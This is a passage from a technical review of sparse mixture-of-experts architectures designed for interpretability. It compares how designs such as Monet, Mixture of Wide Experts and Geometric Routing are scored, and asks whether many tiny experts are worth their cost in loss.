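| Monet | Groups of experts | Accuracy lost after deletion | No |
| Mixture of Wide Experts | Output coordinates | Specificity of descriptions | No |
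| Geometric Routing | Experts, and their positions in the router's space | Labels by hand, changes in word probabilities | Only within one layer |
| SA-MoE | Writes to the routing state | Match between recorded and measured influence | Partly, across layers |

The designs can't be ranked by these scores because the scores measure different things. The coverage score of 0.428 reflects how well the best neurons detect pieces on a chessboard, and the specificity score of 0.523 reflects how distinctive descriptions of text are. Only Yang's chess test scored two of these designs, MoE-X and Monet, on the same scale.

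Most of the scores also cover only one unit at a time, so they could miss a problem common to sparse designs. A reader of *Interpretable by Construction*, a progress report on a design that builds on Monet, pointed out that two units together can mean something different from what each means alone. The first alone might mean "dog", the second alone "cat", and both together "bird". Training to predict the next token rewards such combinations whenever they lower the loss, and a layer with 38 active coordinates can hold many of them. The report's author suggested checking whether pairs of experts run together more often than their separate frequencies predict. But a unit for French and a unit for accented letters would also fail that check, even if each had only one meaning. It would be more useful to test whether a pair has an effect that neither unit has alone.

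### Are so many experts worth training?

Monet, Mixture of Wide Experts and Geometric Routing all rely on large numbers of tiny experts. There is some evidence that having more experts makes a model easier to interpret. *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024) removed experts from image classifiers and measured which classes lost accuracy. As the number of experts rose from 32 to 1,024, the accuracy loss from removing one became concentrated in fewer classes. However, a developer with a fixed budget might get a better model from fewer, larger experts.

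The trend towards sparser routing in production models makes the number of experts in Mixture of Wide Experts and Geometric Routing look realistic, but not the experts' small size. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) distinguishes the activation ratio, which is the share of experts that run, from granularity, which rises when the same parameters are divided into more and smaller experts. The two designs' activation ratios are not extreme. Mixture of Wide Experts runs 4.9% of 768 experts and Geometric Routing runs 1.2% of 1,024, while Kimi K3 runs 1.8% of 896. But their experts have only eight hidden units or one, compared with 768 in Qwen3-30B-A3B and 2,048 in DeepSeek-R1. Monet doesn't follow the trend towards sparser routing, because it does the computation of a dense model.

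Theory doesn't settle the question either. In the error formula of *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), the total number of experts $N$ affects only the error from learning to route, which is proportional to $k\ln(eN/k)$, where $k$ is the number of active experts. With eight active experts, going from 128 total experts to 262,144 only triples this error. But the formula includes no benefit from adding experts, so it can't show how many are worth having.

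In the comparison by Mankash and colleagues, the ordinary mixture and the restricted one both had 768 tiny experts, but the ordinary mixture had by far the lowest loss of the three models. The restricted model's lower quality in that experiment probably came mostly from limiting where its experts could write, not from their number or size. Training a version with fewer, larger experts and the same total parameters, and scoring the neurons of both, would show whether tiny experts make a model more readable and how much they raise its loss.
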